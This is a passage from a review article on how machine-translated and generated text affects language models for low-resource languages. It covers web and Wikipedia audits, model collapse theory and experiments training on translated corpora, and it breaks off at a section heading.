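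For the ten best-resourced languages, the average sentence appeared in 4.0 languages. For the ten least-resourced, it appeared in 8.6. Translations of sentences that appeared in eight or more languages also scored 6.2 points lower on an automatic quality scale than translations of sentences that appeared in only two. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machines produced most of the translated text in lower-resource languages, and that this text makes up a large part of all online text in those languages. ParaCrawl's developers provide some independent support. They reported that, in low-resource languages covered by popular translation systems, simple rules for removing the output of common plug-ins eliminated most of the sentence pairs they had collected.

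Sentences that appear in many languages also differ in subject matter. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, and the share classed as conversation and opinion rose from 22.5 per cent among sentences with one translation to 40.1 per cent among those in eight or more languages. A search for 100 of the sentences in eight or more languages found that the vast majority came from articles that took little effort or expertise to write, such as six tips for new boat owners or how to be taken more seriously at work. Somebody probably produced these articles in English to earn advertising money and had them machine-translated into every available language. A model that learns a small language from such pages picks up phrasing carried over from English and very little about the lives of the people who speak the language.

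The paper found that 57.1 per cent of sentences with a translation appeared in three or more languages, but most web text has no translation. Including originals, 9.4 per cent of English sentences and 17.5 per cent of French sentences had at least one translation. The team could not calculate this share for the 36 smallest languages, so the claim about "a large part" of their web is an extrapolation. The quality scores come only from pairs among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. The software that matched the sentences is also more likely to match machine translations than human ones, which would inflate the count.

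The crawls also date from December 2017 to February 2020, and translation systems have added hundreds of languages since then. The method would not catch articles that a chatbot wrote from scratch, because they have no counterpart in another language.

A current figure would require recognising machine translation from the text alone, which is hard. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) gave three general-purpose models from 2025 a mixture of human and machine translations and asked which were which. On one set of Swahili sentences, Claude Opus 4 flagged 27 per cent of the machine translations and 23 per cent of the human ones. At those rates, it would flag nearly the same share of a corpus whether people or machines had translated all of it. It did somewhat better on more conversational Swahili, flagging 37 per cent of the machine translations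 and 17 per cent of the human ones.

Smaller classifiers that the team trained were accurate on text like their training data, but missed many more machine translations on unfamiliar subjects or from unfamiliar systems. Results were better on passages of several sentences than on single sentences. Good machine translation is harder to spot than bad, so detectors will probably miss more of it as systems improve. However, the test compared two kinds of translation, and it may be easier to tell machine-translated Swahili from text originally written in Swahili.

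### Small Wikipedia editions

Thompson and colleagues note that developers typically repeat books and Wikipedia articles several times in a training set because they consider them high quality. For small languages, the repeated Wikipedia articles can be the worst text in the set.

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) reports that the Cebuano and Swedish editions contain millions of automatically produced pages. Wikipedia page counts, which Joshi and colleagues used to sort languages by available data, are therefore a poor measure of how much people have written. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) ran every non-English edition through the kind of filter that developers normally reserve for messy web pages. The filter removed a large percentage of the text, including passages in the wrong language or script, placeholder articles built from templates, and a great deal of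 content from bots (programs that edit automatically).

The share of Wikipedia articles that come from bots or from Wikipedia's own translation tool varies widely between language editions. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) examined 889 articles across many languages and flagged 44 of the 106 Swahili articles (41.5 per cent) as coming from one of these sources, compared with 13.3 per cent overall and at most 7 per cent in most European editions. These figures are approximate because the method identifies bots by their usernames. They also don't measure quality, since a human may have carefully edited an article that began in the translation tool.

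*Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reproduces the September 2025 decision by Wikimedia's Language Committee to close the Greenlandic (Kalaallisut) edition. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine-generated text, at first from experimental Greenlandic translators and later from tools such as Google Translate, had often been nonsense, and a single administrator with academic knowledge of the language had been deleting it. The committee judged that the site could harm Greenlandic by misrepresenting it, and moved the remaining content to an incubator for possible future use.

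*Low-resourced Languages and Online Knowledge Repositories* (2024) observed 14 new contributors to Wikipedia in Afan Oromo, Amharic and Tigrinya, and analysed discussions on Wikipedia's forums. It found that errors made by translation systems and spellcheckers wasted contributors' time.

Pages like the Greenlandic ones can become training data. A translation system trained on the little text available in a language makes many mistakes. If somebody uses it to add articles to a Wikipedia edition that few speakers edit, the mistakes stay. Dataset builders then copy the edition. WikiMatrix consists entirely of Wikipedia text, and the Pretoria collection includes Wikipedia among its main sources. Developers train the next translation system on these datasets, or have a model write new examples from the articles, as in grounded generation. Kreutzer and colleagues describe a further step, in which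 developers use a translation system trained on web data to translate training material for other models.

Each of these steps happens, but none of these audits traced a particular bad sentence through the whole cycle. Theorists of model collapse have shown mathematically that the quality lost in each cycle would depend on how much human text remains in the training data. Closing an edition stops new errors from entering through that site, but older copies remain in the datasets and speakers lose a place to write.

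### From bad text to worse models

An audit alone can't show how bad data affects a model, but Kreutzer and colleagues had a small amount of evidence on this. For 21 languages, they compared their quality ratings with the scores of a translation model whose developers had used two of the audited datasets and similar material. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct sentences, 0.66 with the amount of data, and 0.73 with the product of the two, which estimates the number of good sentences. This suggests that a large, dirty dataset can be more useful than a small, clean one if it contains more good sentences. But 21 languages is a small sample, and the languages with more data also tended to have cleaner data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of quantity and quality well.

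*How Good is Your Wikipedia?* also trained language models on both raw and filtered text. The models trained on filtered text mostly matched or beat those trained on raw text, with the largest gains in the lowest-quality editions. The filtered sets were smaller, so the discarded text had on the whole been useless or harmful to the models. The experiment only compared training with and without the discarded text, so it doesn't show how much the same models would have gained from new writing by speakers.

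## What theory predicts about training on generated text

Filtering bad text out of a small language's corpus leaves even less to train on, and an obvious remedy is to have a model generate more. Theorists have worked out some limits on how much generated text can teach a model about a language, and others on rare words and forms, which tend to disappear when models train on other models' output.

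### The information argument

Suppose a model has learned Chichewa only from 5,000 collected sentences, none of which contains the idiom for a woman's waters breaking. If the model then writes a million new sentences, it might produce the idiom by chance, but nothing would distinguish it from the model's mistakes. A second model trained on those million sentences therefore could not learn that the idiom was correct.

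The general result is called the data processing inequality. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to synthetic data. Call the language as people use it X, the collected data D and the trained model Z. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures, in bits, how much knowing the model reduces uncertainty about the language. If the model depends only on D and on random choices during training, then

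I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D).

The information that D and Z together carry about X can be written as I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) or as I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z). The term I(X; Z | D) is the information the model adds about the language given the data, and it is zero because the model learned only from the data. So I(X; Z) equals I(X; D) minus I(X; D | Z). Since I(X; D | Z) can't be negative, the model can't carry more information about the language than the data does. The same reasoning applies to any text the model generates and any later model that learns only from that text.

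A similar result holds for Fisher information, which measures how precisely a sample can be used to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the share of speakers who use a certain plural. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves that a synthetic sample contains no more Fisher information than the original sample. If a project surveys 500 speakers and has a model simulate a million more from their answers, its estimate of that share should be no more precise than the 500 allow. The paper also warns that combining synthetic data with the real data that trained the generator counts the same evidence twice unless the analysis accounts for the overlap.

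### What can add information

The inequality is a theorem, but its premise doesn't hold in most synthetic data projects because something other than D enters the process. Li and colleagues call such a process "information-open". If S is the outside signal, the limit rises to I(X; D) + I(X; S | D), where the second term counts only the information about the language that S adds to D.

Prompts and supplied documents can be such a signal, like the dictionary words and human-written samples that improved the Hitu text. An Assamese Wikipedia page may add less than it seems to, because the generating model has probably already seen it in pretraining, but it can still steer the model towards Assamese subjects.

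Knowledge from other languages matters more. A large model is trained on huge amounts of English and perhaps some text in related languages, so D is only part of what it learns from. If it has learned enough Chichewa, it can explain photosynthesis in the language without having been trained on any Chichewa text about the subject. But English text contains little about how Chichewa speakers describe labour, so training on other languages helps far more with general knowledge than with idiom.

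Speakers who filter the output also add information, but accepting or rejecting a sentence supplies at most one bit, and they can choose only among sentences that the model produced. A speaker who rewrites a sentence can add words that the model has never seen. The Ekpeye speakers who more or less rewrote the machine-drafted questions in *Global PIQA* were doing something close to direct data collection.

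Synthetic data has worked so well in mathematics and programming because answers can be checked automatically. A model can produce thousands of attempted solutions, and a proof checker or a set of software tests throws out the wrong ones. Li and colleagues argue that such training works because of this outside signal, which carries information the model lacked. No comparable checker exists for judging whether a sentence is good Hitu. An AI judge can fill the role only if it has information about the language that the generator lacks, and the judge that Sinanta and colleagues tried overrated Hitu text.

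A model that judges responses can also drift. Li and colleagues describe a judge that had to infer the standards for good responses from context, with no outside standard to correct it. They repeatedly trained it on its own earlier verdicts while the responses it judged stayed the same, and it became steadily harsher until it rejected nearly everything.

Synthetic data can help even when it adds no information, by making existing information easier to learn. The data processing inequality limits what a perfect learner could extract, and real training extracts much less. Back-translation, for example, lets a translation system learn from human text that has no human translation.

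*Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026), which studies measurements over time rather than language, describes another way this can happen. It compares sampling from a generator to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels but no resolution. It proves this for unbiased estimates, which are right on average, so any gain must come from the bias the generator introduces by smoothing the data. Smoothing can help when a sample is small and noisy because it removes random quirks, though it adds some systematic error. In a language corpus, however, a rare but genuine word can look like a random quirk, so smoothing could remove it too.

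### Why rare forms disappear

If speakers use a word in one sentence in 10,000 and a model has learned this rate exactly, there is about a 61 per cent chance (0.9999 to the power of 5,000) that the word will not appear in 5,000 sentences the model generates.

If the language has 1,000 equally rare words, about 610 will be missing after one round. The other 390 or so will be about two and a half times as common as they should be. The average frequency of rare words stays the same, so checking only the average won't reveal the loss. If the next model trains only on these sentences and generates 5,000 more, the share of words lost rises to about 73 per cent, and after a third round to 79 per cent.

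Generating more text reduces this loss. With 50,000 sentences, the chance of missing the word falls below 1 per cent. But the same arithmetic applies to human text. If a project collects 5,000 sentences from speakers, the word has the same 61 per cent chance of being absent, and generating more text from that collection will not reliably restore it. The project would need more human text or some other outside source.

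In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved that if models are repeatedly trained on generated text with no new data added, low-probability items vanish early and eventually only one item is left. The proof assumes that each model copies the frequencies in its training data perfectly, so the only errors come from random sampling.

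How long this takes depends on how much text each model generates. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a simplified language model that learns which word follows a given context, and proved upper and lower limits on the expected number of rounds before only one word is left. For two equally common words, the expected number is at least 1,000 rounds with 1,000 samples per round, and between 10 and 46 with ten samples per round. Total collapse is therefore far off when samples are plentiful, but rare forms start to disappear in the first round.

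### When sampling favours the common form

So far the model has sampled in proportion to the true frequencies, but developers often lower a setting called temperature to make output more predictable. At temperature T, the system raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature makes common options more likely.

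Suppose speakers use a regional variant 10 per cent of the time and the standard form the other 90 per cent. Generating text at a temperature of 0.7 raises each share to the power of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, which gives 0.037 for the variant and 0.860 for the standard form. Dividing 0.037 by the sum of the two gives the variant's new share, about 4.2 per cent. If the next model learns exactly that share and also generates text at 0.7, the variant falls to 1.1 per cent, and another round reduces it to 0.2 per cent.

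The table shows the same calculation for other ways of mixing the data. Each figure is the variant's share of that round's training data.

| Training data in each round | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic text only | 10% | 4.2% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 10% fresh human text, 90% latest synthetic text | 10% | 4.7% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 50% fresh human text, 50% latest synthetic text | 10% | 7.1% | 6.2% | 6.0% | 6% |
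| All earlier data, plus an equal-sized synthetic batch each round | 10% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 4.6% | 0%, very slowly |

Fresh human text stops the variant from disappearing but doesn't restore its true share. Even when half of each round's data is fresh, the share the model learns settles at 6 per cent, and at a temperature of 0.7 it writes the variant only about 2 per cent of the time. Generating more text doesn't correct the skew, because the skew comes from how the system samples.

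These figures are calculated, not measured in a real dialect. The calculation assumes that the model chooses between two interchangeable forms and has learned the share of each perfectly. Real systems apply the temperature to each piece of a word in turn, so the actual loss could be larger or smaller.

Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) proved in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* that a broad class of models trained on their own output, along with all earlier data, eventually degenerate at any sampling temperature other than 1 unless enough outside data is added in each round. At temperatures below 1, the model ends up with a small set of outputs. Above 1, it ends up choosing evenly among a large set, so mistakes become as common as correct forms.

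*Lost in Retraining* (2025) finds that a single outside data point may be enough to prevent complete collapse in one family of simple statistical models. But preventing collapse does not ensure that a community's way of speaking is adequately represented. With 10 per cent fresh text, the variant in the table survives indefinitely at about an eighth of its real share.

### Replacing and accumulating

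Much of the alarm about model collapse comes from experiments in which each model's output replaced the data before it. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on English Wikipedia text. They used it to generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned a new copy on that, and repeated the process for nine generations. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, fell from 115 to 34 after the first fine-tuning. It was 20 to 28 points higher in the later models, which were trained on generated text.

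Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The models generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which favours common wording much as sampling at a low temperature does. Performance fell only slightly when each round of training included a random 10 per cent of the original data.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the training data with each new synthetic batch against keeping the original data and adding each batch to it. They trained small language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories in English. Error on held-out stories rose each round when synthetic stories replaced the earlier ones, and stayed level or fell when they were added. This held at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0. GPT-3.5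 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment is a fair test of the mechanism but weak evidence of what would happen with text written by people.

They also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Let d be the number of input variables, T the number of examples in each batch and σ² the amount of random noise. The first model, trained on real data, has an error of σ²d/(T − d − 1). If each new batch replaces the earlier data, the error of the nth model is n times as large. If the batches accumulate, it is larger by a factor of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The sum stays small because the ith batch makes up 1/i of the data when it is added, and its noise adds error in proportion to the square of that fraction.

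Adding synthetic data in this setting does limited harm, so the result is usually, and fairly, read as good news. But the synthetic data never reduces the error below that of the first model, as the information argument would suggest for a method with no smoothing. The error is 1.25 times the first model's after one synthetic batch and 1.36 times after two. The amount of real data matters much more. With 100 input variables, a first model trained on 200 real examples has about 100 times the error of one trained on 10,000, while accumulating synthetic data multiplies either error by at most 1.64.

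A stable average can also hide the loss of details. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the test on a model that generates images of faces, accumulating data greatly slowed the decline. The model still produced the main kinds of variation, such as gender, but no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. Dialect words may disappear in the same way, though a test on faces can't confirm this.

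Seddik and colleagues studied repeatedly training a model on a mixture of a fixed set of real data and the latest model's output. They proved that the model drifts only a limited distance from the first model, however many rounds there are. Their guarantee that it stays very close requires exponentially less synthetic data than real data, though larger amounts may also be safe. They also trained a small model on Shakespeare's text, one character at a time. It drifted steadily further with synthetic data alone but stayed stable when real data was included.

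Training only on synthetic data need not cause collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models trained on one another's output. It proves, for a range of simple settings, that a model collapses if it is downstream of an unstable source, such as a model repeatedly trained on its own output, but not if it trains only on the output of a stable model. The second case resembles the common practice of training a small model once on text from a larger one. The small model would avoid collapse but would still inherit the larger model's gaps in knowledge.

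### Filtering against a narrow sample

Developers usually filter synthetic text before training on it. A good filter can add information, but a narrow one can make the loss of variety worse. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied institutions, such as hospitals and banks that can't share records, that have only a small, unrepresentative set of real examples and keep the synthetic ones that most resemble it. They proved that, for bell-shaped distributions, this selection eventually removes all variety, even if the institution keeps every earlier batch, including the real data. Their simulations showed the same pattern.

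A language project can easily lose dialect forms by filtering generated text against a narrow reference. A team that kept only the Javanese sentences closest to Sinanta and colleagues' dictionary, which leans toward Yogyakarta usage, would throw out Arekan forms in every round, and each round would look like an improvement by the team's own measure. Qiao and colleagues found that filtering against a reference built jointly from several institutions reduced this kind of loss. For a language project, the equivalent would be checking output with speakers from several regions.

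Counting examples can also give false reassurance. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image models for six rounds on small mixtures of real and synthetic pictures of clothing, with some random distortion of the synthetic ones. By the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their proper share. Other items had drifted into the category while real-looking bags dropped out. A developer who counts the sentences that software labels as Luganda could be falsely reassured in the same way, although nobody has yet run this test on text.

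### Whether low-resource communities suffer first

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that model collapse will reach low-resource and marginalised communities first and affect them most severely. Their term covers groups that lack money or computing power as well as those with little data. They give several reasons:

- Synthetic text can more easily overwhelm a small body of human text, and such communities' languages, dialects and views often sit in the rare part of the data to begin with.
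- Synthetic data may change how fast models improve with more data. In one simplified mathematical model, a tenfold cut in error takes ten times as much data if all of it is real and 100 times as much if a tenth of it is synthetic. Communities that can't afford more real data would be stuck at a lower level.
- Communities may have to publish synthetic text to keep their language visible in large datasets, at the risk of contaminating their own data.

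Jarvis and colleagues also expect generated text to make up a larger share of the total in poorer places, because anyone with a phone can generate text, while how much people write online depends on money and access. This is plausible but still a forecast, although machines already seem to produce much of the translated text online in smaller languages. They acknowledge that if every language had the same share of synthetic text, high-resource languages might suffer more at first.

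Their own evidence is limited, and they call it preliminary. They used GPT-2, a 2019 model trained mainly on English, to score sentences in several languages written in the Latin alphabet. Low-resource languages had higher perplexity, which put them nearer the tail. When the team added generated samples, the languages' scores moved closer together. But the two languages that shifted most were Swedish and Polish, which have plenty of digital text. The test also relies on scores from one English-centred model, so it shows little about what would happen to a multilingual model over several rounds of training.

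Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had already argued against such alarm. They read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, including rising average error, loss of variety, loss of rare data and the appearance of invented data. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same chart shows collapse. Many of the most severe predictions assume that each model's output replaces all earlier data, but in practice earlier data remains available. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that average error will not grow without limit when synthetic data accumulates alongside real data.

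They also argue that collapse would be extremely slow. In one simple model, the expected number of rounds before total collapse grows in proportion to the amount of data. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing any effect.

Jarvis and colleagues reply that this assumes a wealth of data, which many languages don't have. They are right, but in the same simple model, a language with only 10,000 tokens would still take thousands of rounds to collapse completely, far more than anybody will run. Scarcity matters more if each context is considered separately, as Seddik and colleagues do. A small corpus may contain only ten examples of what follows a particular word, and the limits for ten samples are 10 to 46 rounds. But neural networks share what they learn between contexts, so the figure for a real model is unknown.

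The two papers disagree less about rare data. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some of it and say that the harm often falls on particular subgroups, but they leave open how much will be lost and how quickly. They also cite Marchi and colleagues among the reassuring results on accumulation, although that paper's main finding is that accumulation fails at any temperature other than 1 unless outside data keeps being added. Their case against catastrophic collapse is strong, but a minority dialect's forms can still disappear while the average error barely changes.

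### From simple models to real languages

Nobody has yet shown that models collapse sooner in low-resource languages than in others. Jarvis and colleagues point out that most experiments use theoretical models, tightly controlled datasets or high-resource settings. The proofs hold for the simplified models they describe, and the simulations mostly involve English text or images. Extending either set of results to languages such as Hitu or Chichewa is still conjecture.

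These theoretical models mostly treat each word or phrase as a separate item, so one that is missing from the data is lost permanently. A real language model can often build a word it has never seen from familiar parts. This could protect a language like Swahili, which forms long words by joining smaller units, but it would not protect an idiom or a local name, which a model can't work out from its parts. Jarvis and colleagues list languages with long words and code-switching among the open questions, and suspect that collapse may take a different form in each.

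The usual practice also differs from the experiments. A developer who needs Assamese training data normally takes one batch from a large multilingual model instead of feeding a model its own output for ten rounds, so the effect of a single step matters more than the proofs about endless repetition. That step can bring real gains, because the large model may know a lot that the Assamese data lacks. It can also do much of the damage to rare forms. In the worked example, the regional variant's share falls from 10 to 4.2 per cent in the first round, a larger loss than in all later rounds combined.

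## Experiments with machine-translated training text

Machine translation experiments are the most direct way to measure what a single batch of synthetic text does to a model. Researchers train one model on native text, which speakers wrote in the target language, and an otherwise identical model on text translated from English. They then test both in the target language.

*Pretraining Language Models Using Translationese* (2024), an early comparison, reports that Hindi and Gujarati models trained only on translated text scored slightly below models trained on clean native text, and that further training on web text raised the translation-trained models' scores. The models trained from scratch had at most 85 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards.

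### Indonesian and Tamil

A larger model might make better use of translated text, or it might only get better at imitating its flaws. Velasco and Roque (2025) tested this in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* by training models of 124, 355 and 774 million parameters on Indonesian and on Tamil. They translated about 4 billion tokens of English, half of it from educational web pages, using small open systems that worked sentence by sentence. These systems score 38.7 BLEU into Indonesian and only 4.6 into Tamil. BLEU scores tend to be low for languages like Tamil, which pack a lot into each word, but the Tamil translations were probably still poor.

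The native-only models were trained on 4.3 billion tokens of Indonesian or 5.0 billion of Tamil. The translated-only models were trained on 2.9 billion tokens of Indonesian or 4.8 billion of Tamil. A third group consisted of translated-only models trained further on native text, using 1.0 billion tokens in Indonesian or 2.5 billion in Tamil.

Velasco and Roque first measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on 200 million tokens of native text that no model had trained on. Among the models trained on ordinary translated text, the larger ones had lower loss, so they were learning more than the quirks of translation. After further training on native text, they outperformed native-only models trained on the same amount of native text. In Tamil, they also outperformed the model trained on all 5.0 billion native tokens, despite training on half as much native text.

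The table gives test scores for the largest models. A dash means that the pair did not run that test.

| Pretraining text | Indonesian syntax | Tamil syntax | Indonesian inference | Tamil sentiment | Indonesian toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 37.1 | 75.8 | 41.0 |
| Native only | 57.4 | 70.9 | 56.6 | 86.2 | 54.7 |
| Translated only | 49.7 | 62.8 | 61.6 | 90.6 | 45.2 |
| Translated, then some native | 54.5 | 72.8 | 61.4 | 92.1 | 48.3 |

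The syntax test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, and a model is right when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing scores 50 per cent, so the translated-only Indonesian model learned nothing this test could detect, and the native-only model was not far above guessing. Native Tamil scores went from 71.5 to 62.8 to 70.9 as the models grew, which suggests that scores vary by several points by chance. The gain from continuing training on native text is more reliable, since it appeared in all 12 comparisons and ranged from 2.6 to 10.9 points.

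For the other tests, Velasco and Roque fine-tuned every model on English examples they had translated. Translated pretraining worked at least as well as native pretraining for Tamil sentiment (judging whether a review is positive) and for inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). This is a strong result for synthetic data, though the translated fine-tuning examples may have favored models pretrained on translated text.

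On toxicity detection, by contrast, native pretraining added nearly 14 points over no pretraining, while translated pretraining added about 4. Another billion tokens of native text recovered only a third of the difference. Velasco and Roque attribute this to cultural nuance, which is plausible because what counts as an insult varies from place to place. But educational web pages contain few insults to translate, so the models may have lacked exposure to informal language as much as to Indonesian culture. Velasco and Roque recommend translating examples for tasks like sentiment and saving the annotation budget for tasks like toxicity.

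The pair also had a language model rewrite the English in simpler words and shorter sentences to make it easier to translate. This cut the number of distinct words from 12.7 million to 9.6 million. In one passage, the idiom "his bark is worse than his bite" became a description of a person who is grumpy but harmless. Models trained on translations of the simplified text predicted native text worse at every size. After further training on native text, their syntax scores were no worse on the whole, so simplification seems to have harmed vocabulary and variety more than grammar.

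### One English source in 36 languages

A project with bigger models and far more text followed in July 2026. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated 155 million English web pages, or about 100 billion tokens, into 36 languages, nearly all European, producing about 4.8 trillion tokens. The collection has 178 billion tokens of Maltese, compared with 1.0 billion in the largest comparable native collection, and 167 billion of Irish, compared with 1.1 billion. For German, the native collection is larger, with 609 billion tokens compared with 112 billion translated ones.

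To test the translated text, the team trained models of about 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The baseline was an otherwise identical model trained on native web pages from the HPLT collection. Averaged over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translated text matched the baseline's final score after about 28 billion tokens, or 72 per cent fewer. After the full 100 billion tokens, they scored about 15 per cent higher than the baseline (for example, 46 instead of 40).

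The English pages came from the top-quality part of an already filtered collection, while the native baseline was not filtered as strictly. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that the whole gain could come from the better source text rather than from translation. The gain would still matter to a developer, because equally strict filtering would leave very little native text in a smaller language. The realistic choice is therefore between a lot of good translated text and a small amount of good native text.

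The team trained each model only once, at a single size, so the variation between runs is unknown. The native Danish collection holds fewer than 100 billion tokens, so its model was probably trained on some pages more than once, which may have slightly hurt its performance. Most importantly, the five languages in the main comparison are all fairly well resourced. Even Danish has about 60 times as much native text as Maltese. The team has no evidence that translated text helps the languages that gained the most of it.

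### What translated tests reward

Most of the tests behind the 15 per cent gain were translated from English. Suppose one includes an American school question about photosynthesis, translated into Swedish. Many English pages explain photosynthesis in much the same terms, so a translated corpus contains many such explanations. Swedish people write about photosynthesis too, but they also write about Swedish politics, cabins and football, which aren't on the test. A model trained on translated English has therefore read more about the topics that are.

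Idahl and colleagues used embeddings to check whether test questions were closer to translated or native training text. Embeddings are lists of numbers that software assigns to texts so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. For each test question, the researchers searched both collections together for the 20 training documents with the closest embeddings and counted how many were translated. A share of 50 per cent would mean that neither collection was closer to the test. The share was 82 per cent on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 53 per cent on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage. On HellaSwag, native text was closer in some languages.

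As the team says, this doesn't show that similar content caused the higher scores. It does rule out the idea that these tests are neutral between the two kinds of text. Leakage of test questions into the training data is unlikely to explain the higher scores, because the team found wording from the tests in only about 35,000 of the 155 million English pages, and a smaller English model trained without those pages did just as well.

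The gains still have value despite the similarity. A Swedish pupil may well want an explanation of photosynthesis, and a model trained on more science text is better at giving one. But a translated test covers the same material as translated training text, so it has no questions on what that text leaves out. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that many multilingual tests are translated from English, so a developer who relies on the usual tests will tend to overrate translated training data.

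### Norwegian idioms and quiz questions

Norwegian has an unusually good set of tests made by people for the language. Idahl and colleagues trained four models that differed only in their Norwegian text. Two used versions of the native collection, and two used translations by different systems. They tested each model at 11 points during training in both written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk.

One test asks the model to complete a Norwegian idiom. Another uses quiz questions from NRK, the national broadcaster, many of them about Norway. Both native-text models beat both translated-text models on both tests throughout training, in both Bokmål and Nynorsk. The gap on Bokmål idioms hardly changed during training, so training on more translated text was not closing it. English pages rarely give a translator reason to use a Norwegian idiom, and they contain little about Norwegian television or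 local history, so better translation would not fix the problem.

The native-text models also scored higher on average across all 33 Norwegian test configurations. But late in training, the models trained on translated text scored higher on two tests of common sense and elementary science, which Norwegian speakers had adapted from English. That matches the five-language result and suggests that a test's content matters more than its language in determining which kind of text works better.

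Translation works best for subjects that are much the same everywhere. In *TransBERT*, Knafou, Mottin and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 22 million abstracts of life-science papers from English into French and trained a model only on the translations. The model achieved the best results to date on several French life-science tasks. Its corpus had 5.25 billion words, compared with 1.1 billion in the native French corpus used for its main specialist rival, and it received 13 times as many training updates, so the amount of text and training may explain much of its success. French is also one of the easier languages for a translation system. Still, the result is good evidence that translated abstracts are good enough for training hospital software to recognise drug names.

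### Whether the models write translationese

A model can choose the right answer in a multiple-choice test and still write stiff, foreign-sounding prose. Idahl and colleagues translated training text with three systems, two sizes of Tower+ and a family of much smaller models. In the team's own small trial, native speakers of seven languages had rated the larger Tower+ clearly best. Yet three Swedish models, each trained on the output of a different system, got almost identical scores on the standard tests. Going by those scores, a developer would pick the small translation models, which by the paper's figures used between 1,200 and 2,600 kilowatt-hours per language, compared with an average of about 66,000 for Tower+.

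The team then had the trained models continue 100 sentence openings in each of five languages, and asked another AI model, DeepSeek V3.1, which continuations were more fluent. This time the models' ranking matched the quality of the translation systems. The models had evidently picked up flaws in their training text that the multiple-choice tests did not detect. DeepSeek still rated all three at least as fluent as a model trained on native text.

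Human raters were less impressed by the translated-text model than the AI judge was. In a blind comparison with 482 judgements across six languages, they more often preferred the native-text model in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, and the translated-text model only in Bokmål. Half of the judgements were in Swedish and only 20 in Spanish, so the team calls the pattern preliminary. I would still not set it aside in favour of the AI judge's results, because the AI judge is useful only as a substitute for human readers.

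*HPLT 3.0*, from the team behind the native baseline, had already reported encouraging first results with translated text on standard tests and called for deeper study of this kind that prioritizes tests of language quality.

### Translated text as a filter

Developers can train a language model on translated text, or they can use the translated text only to pick out good native text. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Synthetic Data Improve Multilingual Language Model Pretraining?*, tried both approaches in Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Turkish, Chinese and Swahili. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each, or 10 billion for Swahili, which had less text.

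For direct training, Zhu and colleagues translated a collection of informative English passages written by a language model, so both the source text and the translations were synthetic. Compared with training on raw web text in each language, training on the translations raised the average ARC-Challenge score from 23.8 to 26.0. Nearly all ARC-Challenge questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25, and none of these models knew much science. On XCOPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, the average fell from 58.1 to 55.9, and the Vietnamese score fell from 65.8 to 58.0. They use XCOPA as a proxy for fluency. It is an indirect measure, and noisy with only 500 questions per language, but the drop is consistent with the Norwegian results.

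To build the filter, the team trained a small classifier to tell 10,000 translated passages from 10,000 ordinary web pages in the same language. They ran it over the web text, added the highest-scoring native pages to the good examples, and trained it again. They then trained the language model only on the native pages that the classifier ranked highest. With the same share of pages kept, the classifier matched experts' handwritten rules (24.6 against 24.5 on ARC-Challenge) and left the XCOPA average almost unchanged. In Vietnamese, keeping only the best fifth of the pages worked better than keeping more.

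This is a cheap and clever use of synthetic data, since the classifier runs on an ordinary processor and needs no speakers to label pages. But the classifier may not be measuring quality. It distinguished translated passages from web pages with more than 99 per cent accuracy, which would be easy if it had learned to recognise textbook style or patterns typical of one translation system. Such a filter would score an encyclopaedia entry above a lively forum post in dialect. The second round of training should reduce the problem, but Qiao and colleagues showed that a narrow reference can remove variety, and the tests here were also translations from English, some of them made by ChatGPT.

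Filtering also requires enough text to select from. Swahili had 1.3 million web documents, compared with 121 million for Indonesian, and its results improved on two tests and worsened on two.

### Generated parallel text for translation systems

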